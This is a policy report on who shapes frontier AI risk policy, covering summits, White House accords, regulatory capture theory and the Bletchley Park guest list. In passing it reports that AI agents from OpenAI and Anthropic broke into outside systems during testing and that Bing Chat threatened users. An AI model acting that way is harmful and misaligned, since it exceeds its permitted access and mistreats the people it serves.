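# Technology executives and public officials in AI risk policy: who takes part and what difference it makes

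## Who makes AI risk policy, and where they meet

AI risk policy consists of the laws, official guidance and public promises that aim to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Such harms include break-ins to computer networks, help with building weapons, and AI systems that act against the wishes of the people running them. Most of the policy concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, develop these models, and governments work out much of the policy in meetings with these firms.

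Officials have defined frontier AI in different ways, and the definition determines which companies a rule covers. In July 2023 the White House published *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a set of company promises. Some applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, with GPT-4 and Claude 2 named as reference points. Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the 2026 US scheme instead sets its threshold by a model's skill at cyber attack and defence, that federal departments measure this skill in classified tests, and that the threshold itself is secret. Days before officials finished that scheme, Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, still listed the meaning of "frontier model" as an open question.

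### The participants

Chief executives are the most visible people on the company side. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, travelled to the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Jensen Huang often joins them at the White House. He heads Nvidia, which makes the chips most AI models run on. Chief executives can commit their companies on the spot, but policy staff do the longer work of drafting and persuading. These staff include Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, and Kent Walker, who holds a similar post at Google.

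These companies want different policies, some of them conflicting, so "industry influence" can refer to several things at once. By Gao's account, OpenAI wants a single federal standard to replace state laws. Anthropic wants mandatory testing, would let the government block a dangerous model, and opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes something as strong. Google has proposed that an independent body, backed by industry and supervised by the federal government, verify voluntary audits. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia defend open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and resist early limits on models themselves.

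Heads of government and ministers host the meetings and sign the declarations, while presidential advisers and senior officials do more of the detailed negotiation. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick shared the lead in Washington in August 2026. Regulators have legal powers to investigate, restrict or punish. The United States had no dedicated AI regulator at that point, but existing agencies could still act. In June 2026, for example, a directive from the Commerce Department's export control bureau led Anthropic to withdraw two of its top models.

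Several governments also run AI safety or security institutes, whose technical staff test models and advise ministers. Britain has the AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is an independent division of the Commerce Department. By November 2026 the center's staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which raised concerns about that independence. These institutes are the closest thing governments have to their own source of facts about the models, so their independence from both politicians and companies matters.

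The remaining participants are academics and civil society, a term for organisations that belong to neither government nor business, such as charities, unions and campaign groups. In practice the boundaries between types of participant are unclear, so any count by type depends on how borderline organisations are classified. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the official list of organisations at the first summit, puts academia and civil society under one heading. That heading covers universities and campaign groups like the Algorithmic Justice League, but also Cohere for AI, the research arm of an AI company, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British state funding body. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, appears among the companies.

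### Why governments need the companies

Outsiders cannot examine a frontier AI model before its release unless the company that holds it cooperates. The US order of June 2026 therefore asks companies to share previews of powerful models, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Under the scheme that followed, the government and a group of "trusted partners" may get up to 30 days of early access. The order also says that it must not be read as creating a compulsory licence. In September, President Donald Trump said it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", as quoted in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

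The second holding is computing power. Training and running a frontier model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. According to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), the United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. A few corporations own much of the American share. Most other countries therefore depend on the foreign firms they would like to regulate.

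Safety test results also shape policy. Companies run most of the tests on their own models and usually decide what to publish. Shortly before a White House meeting in August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each confirmed that their AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into outside systems during testing.

Companies and the government depend on each other. In late June 2026, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, and officials approved the users one by one. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that the American scheme amounts to "soft compliance" because a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. The events of June support this strong reading, even though the scheme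 is formally voluntary.

### The places of contact

The best-known forum is the AI summit series, a set of intergovernmental meetings that began in Britain in 2023. It was originally meant to be a small working group. Matt Clifford, an organiser, spoke of splitting attendance roughly equally among cabinet ministers, chief executives, academics and civil society (UKTN, *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’*, 2023). The series has since grown and is now closer to a trade fair, with diplomatic talks as a smaller part of the event.

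| Summit | Date | Host | Scale | Main document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | About 100 attendees planned | Bletchley Declaration, signed by 28 governments |
| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | Leaders' session held online; 16 companies made the main pledge | Frontier AI Safety Commitments |
| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India | Participants from over 100 countries | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI |
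| New Delhi | 16–21 February 2026 | India | Over 100 countries, more than 20 heads of state, 60 ministers and 500 AI leaders | New Delhi Declaration, adopted by 88 countries and international organisations |

The New Delhi figures come from techUK (2026), the British technology industry's trade association, and from Nolan. Another half a million people visited the exhibition next door. The summit's size did not bring more attention to severe risks. Its declaration left out frontier AI altogether, as IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* points out. This may be partly because the summit series has no permanent organisation and each host sets the agenda. To address this weakness, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a lasting secretariat and two tracks of participation, so that a wide public event does not crowd out technical work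 on frontier AI. The next summit is in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss government expects to spend about six million francs on it and has said that sponsors will have no influence, according to La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026).

The United Nations now runs a separate Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its first session, in Geneva in July 2026, drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The United States has little interest in such bodies, and its delegation chief in New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, rejected global governance of AI outright.

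White House meetings are smaller and lead to more specific promises. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the first set on 21 July 2023 (Akin Gump, *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*, 2023). In August 2026 representatives of more than ten firms met privately with officials to go through the new review scheme. On 29 September Trump gave a lunch for the chief executives, which the vice president, the treasury secretary and the speaker of the House of Representatives also attended (Kinnard, *'We can't stifle it'*, 2026). Six companies signed an accord that day. A White House task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026), and in December it met the same six companies to set deadlines.

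The pledges from these gatherings are voluntary commitments, which are public promises by a company to a government that carry no legal penalty if broken. Trump called the September accord "morally binding". One common promise is to publish a safety framework, a document in which a company says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Companies that signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) agreed to set their risk thresholds in advance and keep checking that their safeguards hold risks below them.

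In legislative hearings, elected members question invited witnesses, often including company executives, in public and on the record. In a written consultation, a government department publishes a draft or a list of questions, and anyone may reply by a deadline. Consultations are the most open of these channels, but they also give the largest advantage to those with staff to write replies.

Advisory boards are standing panels of outsiders who advise officials. After the September lunch, Trump suggested a similar committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Private meetings leave the least public record, and people may learn only that one took place, as with the dinner described in CBS News' *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

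Access varies a good deal between these places. After the August meeting, the White House did not publish its review scheme, and more than 25 organisations from left and right wrote to ask for its release. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller and open-source developers had mostly missed the preview, so the largest companies knew the rules while their competitors had to guess. Critics made a related complaint about New Delhi, which techUK reports even though it represents the industry. They said that chief executives had sessions that put them on a level with governments, while unions and human rights groups had no comparable platform.

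### Access, influence and control

People who take part in policy discussions do not necessarily change the outcome, so this report distinguishes access, influence and control. Access means being heard by decision-makers, influence means changing what they decide, and control means deciding in their place.

Suppose a ministry is drafting a rule that companies must test whether new models can help with biological weapons. One company has access, because its chief executive meets with the ministry and makes its case, though the draft doesn't change. A second company has influence, because it suggests that the rule cover only models above a certain size, and the ministry, which had planned to cover all of them, copies that sentence into the final text. A third company has control over whether its model is judged safe to sell, because it tests the model and makes that decision itself, with no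 official checking, whatever the rule requires.

Influence is harder to establish in real cases, mainly because no one can observe what officials would have decided without the company. Amodei spoke with the president over dinner and again at the September lunch, and had called for safeguards and a slower pace of development. On the day of the lunch, Trump promised that he would "never stifle" the technology. The promise suggests that Amodei's access did little to advance his case for a slower pace, although the accord signed that day contained some safety measures.

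It is harder to tell why the government left open-weight models out of the review. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had argued against early restrictions on these models, and all three attended the August meeting, so they may have persuaded the officials. But the officials may have had their own reasons, such as wanting American open models to compete with Chinese ones, and attendance at the meeting is not enough to show which explanation is right.

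The September accord has elements of access, influence and control. The lunch gave company leaders access. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that task force chairs and company leaders agreed the deadlines together, which looks like influence, or at least like shared decision-making. Trump also said he would consult industry before naming the person to oversee the agreement. Companies have some control because each designs its own internal safeguards and hires its own outside auditor, whose reports go to a committee of the company's own board. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the deadline as 31 December 2026. Using an outside auditor is a real step away from self-assessment, but how large a step depends on whether anyone outside the company sees the findings and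 can act on them, and the accord came with no means of enforcement.

Whether a seat at these meetings changes the outcome is a separate question from whether the change is good or bad for the public, and the evidence on each is of a different kind. Company engineers may know that a proposed test is useless and save officials from requiring it. They may also talk officials out of a test that works. When this becomes a pattern, scholars call it regulatory capture, in which policy comes to serve the regulated industry. It can be hard to tell whether a company's influence helps the public, as Anthropic's call for compulsory testing shows. If Congress adopted it, a company would have made the rules stricter, which might well protect the public. The testing would also impose a cost that a large company can bear more easily than a small one.

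## Theories of why companies are invited and how they gain influence

Officials who bring companies into AI policymaking usually have a practical argument in mind. It has three premises:

1. Frontier AI companies know things that officials need to know.
2. Officials need the companies' cooperation to carry out a policy.
3. Rules that officials write on their own may fail.

If these are true, officials should hear from the companies before they decide anything. But economists and political scientists have worried for more than fifty years about this kind of contact, because industries can use it to shape regulation in their favor. A ministry may need a company's help and still end up with a worse rule because of it.

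### The case for inviting companies

The premise about knowledge has the most support. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief from the Canadian research institute Mila, von Knebel argues that almost all expertise on frontier AI is inside the firms that a regulator would oversee, and that governments struggle to match their salaries. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, also lists safety tasks for which only a developer could take primary responsibility, such as checking training data for security holes and watching for customers who misuse a model.

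Still, companies may withhold what they know. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on it, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). Governments can also narrow the expertise gap by hiring. Ball, who is sceptical of a central government regulator, accepts that the British and American AI institutes have, by most accounts, hired capable people. Officials do need the companies' information, but a law that compelled disclosure might work better than an invitation, because invited companies choose what to share.

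How much officials need cooperation depends on what they are trying to do. Reiss (2014), in the Wake Forest Law Review, makes the general case that close ties between agencies and industries can improve an agency's information, raise compliance and prevent unintended consequences, and that hostile relations have drawbacks. Ball adds that AI companies hold back from comparing safety findings with each other because they fear antitrust investigations, so they need a go-between they trust. Governments can also compel companies to act, as the directive that led Anthropic to withdraw two models showed. Such orders work well for stopping a release, but officials depend more on goodwill when they need engineers to explain candidly how a model fails.

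Ball gives a good example of rules that fail. Lawmakers had drawn up thresholds to single out the most advanced models. Developers then introduced reasoning models, which owe much of their ability to extra training after the main training run. Many of the thresholds would have missed these models, although they were plainly at the frontier. But companies had commented on at least two measures with such thresholds, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 1047 bill, so their participation does not guarantee that lawmakers will avoid such mistakes.

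*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that legislators cannot gather the detailed, changing knowledge that a technology-specific rule requires, and that the large firms that have it will shape the rule in their own favour. On this view, officials probably shouldn't write a rule if they can't do so without the companies. Dickinson's more radical proposal is to leave most new technology to general law on fraud, injury and contract.

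A middle course is for each developer to argue that its model is safe, in a document called a safety case, and for officials to judge the argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) compares this approach with fixed rules. Developers can often choose better practices than officials could specify. But if officials don't have to specify practices, they may learn less about them and rely more on the industry for information. The way governments choose to regulate therefore partly creates their dependence on companies. The argument as a whole supports giving companies access, but it gives no reason to make that access private or earlier than everyone else's, and it only weakly supports giving them control.

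### Stigler's theory of regulation

The classic statement of the opposing worry is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Scholars now treat the article as the founding text on regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in it.

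Stigler began with the state's power to coerce, which no private firm has. An industry can profit from that power in four main ways: cash subsidies, limits on new competitors, measures that hold back substitute products or promote complementary ones, and price-fixing. Limits on competitors are usually worth more to an industry than cash, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy. American oil import quotas, for instance, cost consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices. Stigler estimated that refiners would have found $2.5 billion in cash just as attractive if they hadn't had to share it with new refiners. He concluded that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry.

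A democracy can allow this because each voter loses little while the industry has much to gain. Divided among some 200 million Americans, the $5 billion came to about $25 each. Hardly anyone would study oil policy to save that much, but the refiners had every reason to spend heavily on keeping the quotas. Industries can also supply the votes and money that parties need, so a politician who refused favours to ten large industries would face ten efforts to elect a more obliging successor.

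This reasoning fits AI fairly well. A few companies have a great deal at stake, and most voters have little reason to follow the details of model testing. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, expect the market for the best models to stay concentrated, because training one is very expensive and serving another customer is cheap. They list regulatory capture among the dangers of concentration, but also suggest that companies under less competitive pressure may take more care over safety.

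Stigler's evidence was weaker than his claim. One test examined American states' truck weight limits in the early 1930s. The limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, and where railways mostly carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. They were also looser where the roads were better, as one would expect if states were protecting weak roads for the public's benefit. Together these factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel ones. Stigler also studied when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, and admitted that the results were "not robust". A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

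*Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's softer version of the theory, in which rules with real benefits for health or safety can still favour large firms. Drug makers must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which big companies can afford more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make American banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to leave the market. Mandatory testing of AI models would probably favour large developers too, even if nobody designed it to, so a gain for them is weak evidence of capture by itself.

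### A stricter test for capture

Later economists tried to explain how capture happens inside an agency. In *Regulatory Capture*, Dal Bó (2006) reviews their models, including a well-known type with a legislature, a regulator and a firm. The firm knows its own costs, the regulator can sometimes discover them, and the legislature depends on what the regulator reports. The firm therefore has a motive to reward the regulator for withholding what it finds. Other models in the review cover the revolving door (the movement of people between government posts and industry jobs), lobbying through information, and threats. Dal Bó found little empirical evidence to accompany the theory. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter thought this was still broadly true several years later.

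The same two scholars have tried to raise the standard of proof for claims of capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) compare a typical claim to accusing a son of his father's murder because neighbours heard them arguing days earlier. The quarrel would justify investigating the son, but not convicting him. Under their definition, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, anyone who alleges capture must define the public interest, show that regulation consistently or repeatedly moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this shift and acted to bring it about.

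The public interest is often hard to define. Carpenter, in a ProMarket piece, suggests looking at the goals legislators have written into statutes. This doesn't help much with American AI policy, because many of the arrangements are voluntary and no statute sets their goal. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* is more pessimistic, arguing that scholars have looked for an objective way to identify capture and have not found one, because the usual definitions rest on value judgements.

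Intent is also hard to prove, even with a letter as evidence. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which supervised the railways. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied public demand for supervision while its supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Scholars have cited this letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one observer with a stake in the outcome expected to happen.

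A decision that pleases an industry was not necessarily caused by it. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies for broadcasting, and later writers blamed the existing stations, which stood to gain. Moss and Carpenter report that listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision, and that historians found no sign of improper pressure from the stations. *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) lists coincidence of interests and complexity among several innocent explanations for decisions that favour an industry. Complexity matters because an agency that needs specialised facts from an industry may have to make concessions to get them, and the resulting rule can still be better for the public than a ban or no rule.

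Capture also comes in degrees. In the simplest case Moss and Carpenter describe, a rule is worth having if its benefits exceed its costs. Capture is weak if that remains true after subtracting what the public loses through industry influence, and strong if it doesn't. They suspect that strong capture, the only kind that justifies scrapping a rule, is rare. This scheme is less useful for rules that are never adopted. Moss and Carpenter believe that firms now try to weaken or remove regulation more often than they use it to keep rivals out. If an industry blocks a good rule altogether, there is no harmful rule to remove, but the public goes without the benefit. AI policy has so few binding rules that this loss may matter more than the harm from captured ones.

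### Information capture, cultural capture and agenda-setting

Companies can gain influence without bribing anyone. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how AI companies gain influence, and three mechanisms are especially important in theory.

Information capture means gaining influence over regulators by supplying more technical material than others can match or check. It starts when an agency needs facts for a decision and a company has them. The company may release only the facts that help its case, or send more detail than the agency can absorb. If the agency has too few experts to check the material, and outside groups cannot afford to respond to it, the agency ends up basing its decision on the company's version. It also learns little in the process, so it will need the company again. Von Knebel notes that agencies with little money and staff are the most vulnerable.

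Suppose a regulator is considering a rule that would make AI companies run a new safety test. The public gains 10 units of benefit if compliance is cheap and loses 5 if it is expensive. The regulator thinks there is a 60% chance that it is cheap and a 40% chance that it is expensive. Adopting the rule is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 units on average, and doing nothing is worth 0.

Suppose the regulator asks a company that knows the true cost and doesn't want the rule. The company would say the rule is expensive whether or not it is, so its answer carries no information and the odds remain 60 to 40. A regulator who sees this adopts the rule anyway. If the regulator believes the company instead, the rule is dropped and the gain of 4 is lost.

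Now suppose the regulator can commission an independent test of the cost that is right 90% of the time, and adopts the rule only if the test indicates that compliance is cheap. There is a 54% chance (0.6 × 0.9) that compliance is cheap and the test is right, and a 4% chance (0.4 × 0.1) that compliance is expensive and the test is wrong. The value is 0.54 × 10 − 0.04 × 5 = 5.2.

| What the regulator does | Average value to the public |
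|---|---|
| Believes a company that always says "dear" | 0 |
| Adopts the rule without advice | 4 |
| Follows a test that is 90% accurate | 5.2 |
| Knows the true cost | 6 |

The test is therefore worth at most 1.2 to the regulator. If it is only 75% accurate, the value falls back to 4, the same as without the test.

Real companies are rarely so predictable. Suppose a company always says "dear" when compliance is expensive, but also says it in one out of ten cases when compliance is cheap. Its advice is worth 5.4 to the regulator, slightly more than the independent test. If the company bluffs in more than a third of the cheap cases, the regulator does better by ignoring it. Company advice can therefore be very valuable, but only to a regulator that has some idea how often the company bluffs. A regulator without its own experts will find that hard to judge.

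Companies also need a reason to gather information. *Regulatory Capture and Quality* presents a formal model in which the prospect of swaying an official can lead an industry to produce facts that improve the rule. An official whom no one could influence would receive less information, so complete immunity to capture is not generally best in the model.

Outside researchers could supply the independent check, but many of them have ties to the industry. Casper and colleagues cite a study finding that a large majority of computer science academics had taken funding from large technology companies or worked for them. They also examined a prominent article by seventeen authors that called for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt far-reaching AI policy. Five of the seventeen had links to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose. Such links don't make the argument wrong,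 but officials would want to know about them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines public comments on draft rules, which at least leave a record of who supplied which evidence.

Cultural capture is influence that works because officials admire, resemble or mix with people in the industry. The idea comes from Kwak's *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, which studies how American financial regulators came to share the industry's outlook before 2008. According to an account on ProMarket, Kwak argued that officials are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially.

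An official who studied computer science with people now at a frontier AI company might hear their worries about a draft rule over dinner. The official finds the worries reasonable and knows no one in a trade union who might object. When a famous chief executive raises the same worries at a summit, they already sound like common sense. The official then weakens the rule, sincerely believing that this serves the public. An outside observer would find it very hard to distinguish this from an open-minded person being persuaded by a good argument. It may not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, because it can happen without anyone at the company intending it.

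Agenda-setting comes earlier, when people decide which problems and options to discuss. Officials can deal with only a few risks at a time. If companies fund much of the research and help plan the meetings, the risks they study are likely to get priority. Officials then draft rules for those risks, and other risks drop out without anyone having argued against them. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that deskilling (people losing abilities because they hand tasks to AI) and addiction have been neglected in this way, and that corporate initiatives and technical research have too much influence over what counts as AI safety. Von Knebel describes a European case in which an expert group advising the EU on AI ethics dropped the idea of "red lines" for autonomous weapons and surveillance of citizens because industry representatives wanted a "positive vision". Agenda-setting is hardest to detect when, unlike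 in this case, no one proposes the option in the first place.

### Whether warnings of catastrophe serve the companies

Some frontier AI companies warn that their own technology could cause a catastrophe. Critics suspect a commercial motive but disagree about what it is. Some think fear of catastrophe helps large companies by producing expensive rules that small rivals can't afford. Others think it helps by persuading governments to rely on the industry's voluntary standards instead of imposing such rules.

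The suspicion that companies lobby for barriers against competitors follows directly from Stigler. Ball replies that in recent decades the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely" to do so. Large firms have more often exploited existing laws, as Amazon did by growing in ways that antitrust law did not catch. This record comes mostly from an earlier generation of internet businesses, so it is only a rough guide to AI companies.

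The fight over SB 1047 fits either view. The bill would have imposed documentation and review requirements on the largest AI companies, and large parts of the industry fought it hard, according to AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*. Even a large company that wanted barriers against small rivals would oppose a bill that burdened only large companies. Anthropic's support for mandatory testing fits the barriers theory better than most things companies have done, but one would also expect it from a company that believes its own warnings.

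*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies use safety work to steer governments towards voluntary standards. It describes a loop in which companies present their tests for dangerous capabilities as rigorous enough to support a safety framework, while calling the science of testing "nascent" and therefore too young for detailed law. OpenAI did so in 2023 when replying to a government request for comment. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, responding to SB 1047, called the field's youth "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". In this account, companies and governments then pay for more research on testing, which gives the tests more authority and makes the voluntary frameworks that depend on them look sufficient.

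The loop is plausible, and the quotations show that companies used the argument, but not that they were insincere. The science of testing was young, and a company that believed this would have written the same letters. Yew and Judge do not claim that the tests are useless. Anthropic's present support for mandatory testing suggests that a company can stop making the argument as the field matures.

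Independent scientists share the concern about severe risk, which is the main reason to doubt that companies invented it for profit. Casper and colleagues, who work at MIT and Mila, warn that AI could have a "Chernobyl moment" after a long period in which little went wrong. They are also among the sharper critics of industry influence, and they describe how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries played down danger and asked for more evidence before anyone acted. An AI company that plays up danger is doing something different, although it could still use distant dangers to distract from present ones. Whatever a company's motive, its warning may be correct.

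### What officials want

Officials have interests of their own, and some of these favour the industry even before companies lobby them.

One theory concerns national security. Abiri (2025) writes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that since 2022 many policymakers have come to believe that if their country removes safety oversight, it will dominate AI and so become more secure. Abiri thinks this is a serious mistake, because a race without safeguards endangers everyone in it. But officials who hold this belief already want light rules, so a company only has to agree with them.

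Officials also want economic growth, especially if they face elections. Moss and Carpenter discuss the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw American offshore drilling before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill and which many people regard as a textbook case of capture. The political scientist Christopher Carrigan found that the industry did press the agency, but that voters and elected legislators had pushed it in the same direction by giving it aims that were hard to combine. Something similar could happen to an AI agency whose minister expects it both to police the companies and to attract their investment.

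Companies can also gain influence when governments rely on their infrastructure. Ball argues that frontier AI services are becoming a kind of domestic digital infrastructure, like a utility on which much else depends. A government that runs its own services on a company's models, or needs its data centres, would hurt itself by shutting the company down, and officials can realise this without the company making a threat.

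These interests make company influence harder to prove, and they limit what a government could achieve by keeping AI companies at a distance. Other industries would also keep lobbying. Ball points out that lawyers, health care providers, universities and media companies have reasons to seek rules that protect them from competition from AI, and they are some of the most experienced lobbyists in American politics.

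## Guest lists and membership records: who was in the room

Most theories of company influence assume that companies and officials are in contact, and attendance records are the clearest evidence of who meets whom. These records are hard to dispute, because governments have little reason to invent names for a published guest list, but they cover only some of the contact. The fullest record is for the first AI summit, when the host government published a list of every organisation that had confirmed a place.

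### Who went to Bletchley Park

About 150 people attended the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government's list names organisations, not individuals. It has 46 entries for academia and civil society, 40 for industry, 27 for foreign governments and 7 for international bodies such as the United Nations. These 120 organisations shared roughly 150 places, so most of them probably sent one person. Companies and their trade bodies made up a third of the organisations.

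Half of the 40 industry entries were for organisations headquartered in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees*. Thirty-four of the 40 were technology companies, and UKTN classed 18 of those as large, established firms. The other 16 were startups and growing companies, mostly older and larger ones. Google had two entries, one for itself and one for Google DeepMind, and it also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, a trade body with its own place on the list.

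Matt Clifford, one of the organisers, said before the summit that many startups and investors wanted to come but the only companies there would be those "building the most powerful models", so that governments could scrutinise them, UKTN reported. But the final list also included Sony, Salesforce and the German defence startup Helsing, none of which was building frontier AI.

Some organisations are also listed under a wrong or debatable heading. Besides the research arm of Cohere and the British state funding body mentioned earlier, the academic and civil society group includes the Technology Innovation Institute, a laboratory funded by Abu Dhabi's government that signed the Seoul pledge six months later as one of 16 companies. The same group includes the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, an intergovernmental body. The industry group includes EleutherAI and Apollo Research,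 which tests models for deceptive behaviour and was a non-profit at the time. Moving all six to where they seem to belong leaves 44 academic and civil society organisations and 40 from industry, so the errors nearly cancel out.

It matters more that the list puts universities and campaign groups together. Seventeen of the 46 entries are universities or parts of universities, and Oxford appears three times. A computer science department and a human rights charity don't represent the same people, and some academics depend on company funding. No trade union appears on the list.

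### The open letter and the case for a small meeting

Two days before the summit, more than 100 civil society organisations sent an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, calling the event "a missed opportunity". Connected by Data, which campaigns for public involvement in decisions about data, said in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023) that it had coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress (the federation of British unions) and the Open Rights Group (a digital rights organisation).

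Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* reproduces most of the letter. The signatories complained that the summit was closed, that it concentrated on remote risks from frontier AI, and that "the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules" had built those systems. They wanted more attention to existing harms, such as losing a job because of an algorithm's decision or being unfairly profiled for a loan, and asked for the people most exposed to these harms to take part and have a real say in decisions. Signatories included Amnesty International, the American union federation AFL-CIO, which represents 12.5 million workers, and an international confederation whose member unions represent 191 million.

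The guest list supports their complaint about workers, but gives less support to the broader charge that big technology firms dominated the event, at least by number. The Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League all had places, and all three work on the kinds of present harm the letter described. Mozilla signed the letter, and the Mozilla Foundation was on the guest list. The letter acknowledged that the government had included some civil society groups, but called their involvement selective and limited.

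Clifford had already said the meeting would be small because the venue held few people and the organisers wanted a tightly focused discussion, unlike the huge annual UN climate conferences. He denied that the aim was to "pull up the drawbridge". This is a reasonable defence, since ministers and company engineers can probably discuss a technical danger in more depth in a small group. But who should be in that group depends on the subject, which the government had settled before it drew up the guest list. It makes sense to invite the companies that build frontier AI to a meeting about it, but if the subject is how AI affects people's lives, a union has as strong a claim to a place as a chip company.

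The UK government also answered that people could contribute elsewhere. In its summary of these contacts, it describes 24 events before the summit, with ministers at most of them, and says it engaged with hundreds of people and organisations. Its partners were the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute, techUK, the Founders Forum and the British Standards Institution. The first four also had places at the summit, and none of the six represents workers. Some participants warned that complex rules could favour technology giants over small firms and lead to regulatory capture. The government thanked everyone for views that had "helped shape the conversation", but it did not identify any decision that had changed as a result. It published the final summary on 31 October, one day before the summit, when the programme was already public.

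### The chairs and the delegations

The first day of the 2023 AI Safety Summit consisted largely of eight roundtable discussions. No company executive chaired any of them, according to the chairs' summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

| Roundtable | Chair | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of frontier AI | François-Philippe Champagne | Canadian minister |
| Unpredictable advances | Yi Zeng | Chinese Academy of Sciences |
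| Loss of control | Josephine Teo | Singaporean minister |
| Effects on society | Marietje Schaake | Stanford Cyber Policy Institute |
| What developers should do | Michelle Donelan | British minister |
| What national policymakers should do | Rebecca Finlay | Partnership on AI |
| What the international community should do | Tino Cuéllar | Carnegie Endowment |
| What scientists should do | Angela McLean | Chief scientific adviser to the British government |

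Four chairs were officials and four came from research or non-profit bodies, but the categories overlap. Large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences is a state institution.

The chairs could steer the discussions, and they also helped the government settle what it published. Although 40 industry organisations were present, the record included conclusions that would not have pleased the companies. Donelan's group agreed that company policies were "just the baseline" and did not replace government regulation. Teo's group raised the possibility of pausing some aspects of frontier AI development, and McLean's put the burden of proving safety on the companies selling the systems. Schaake's group urged governments to seek out ordinary citizens, including young people, for their advisory boards. None of these conclusions was binding, however,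 so the companies could accept them easily. The summaries also don't record who argued for or against each point.

The roundtable topics also partly support the open letter. Three of the eight dealt with dangers from the most advanced models, and only one was mainly about effects on society such as crime, elections and inequality.

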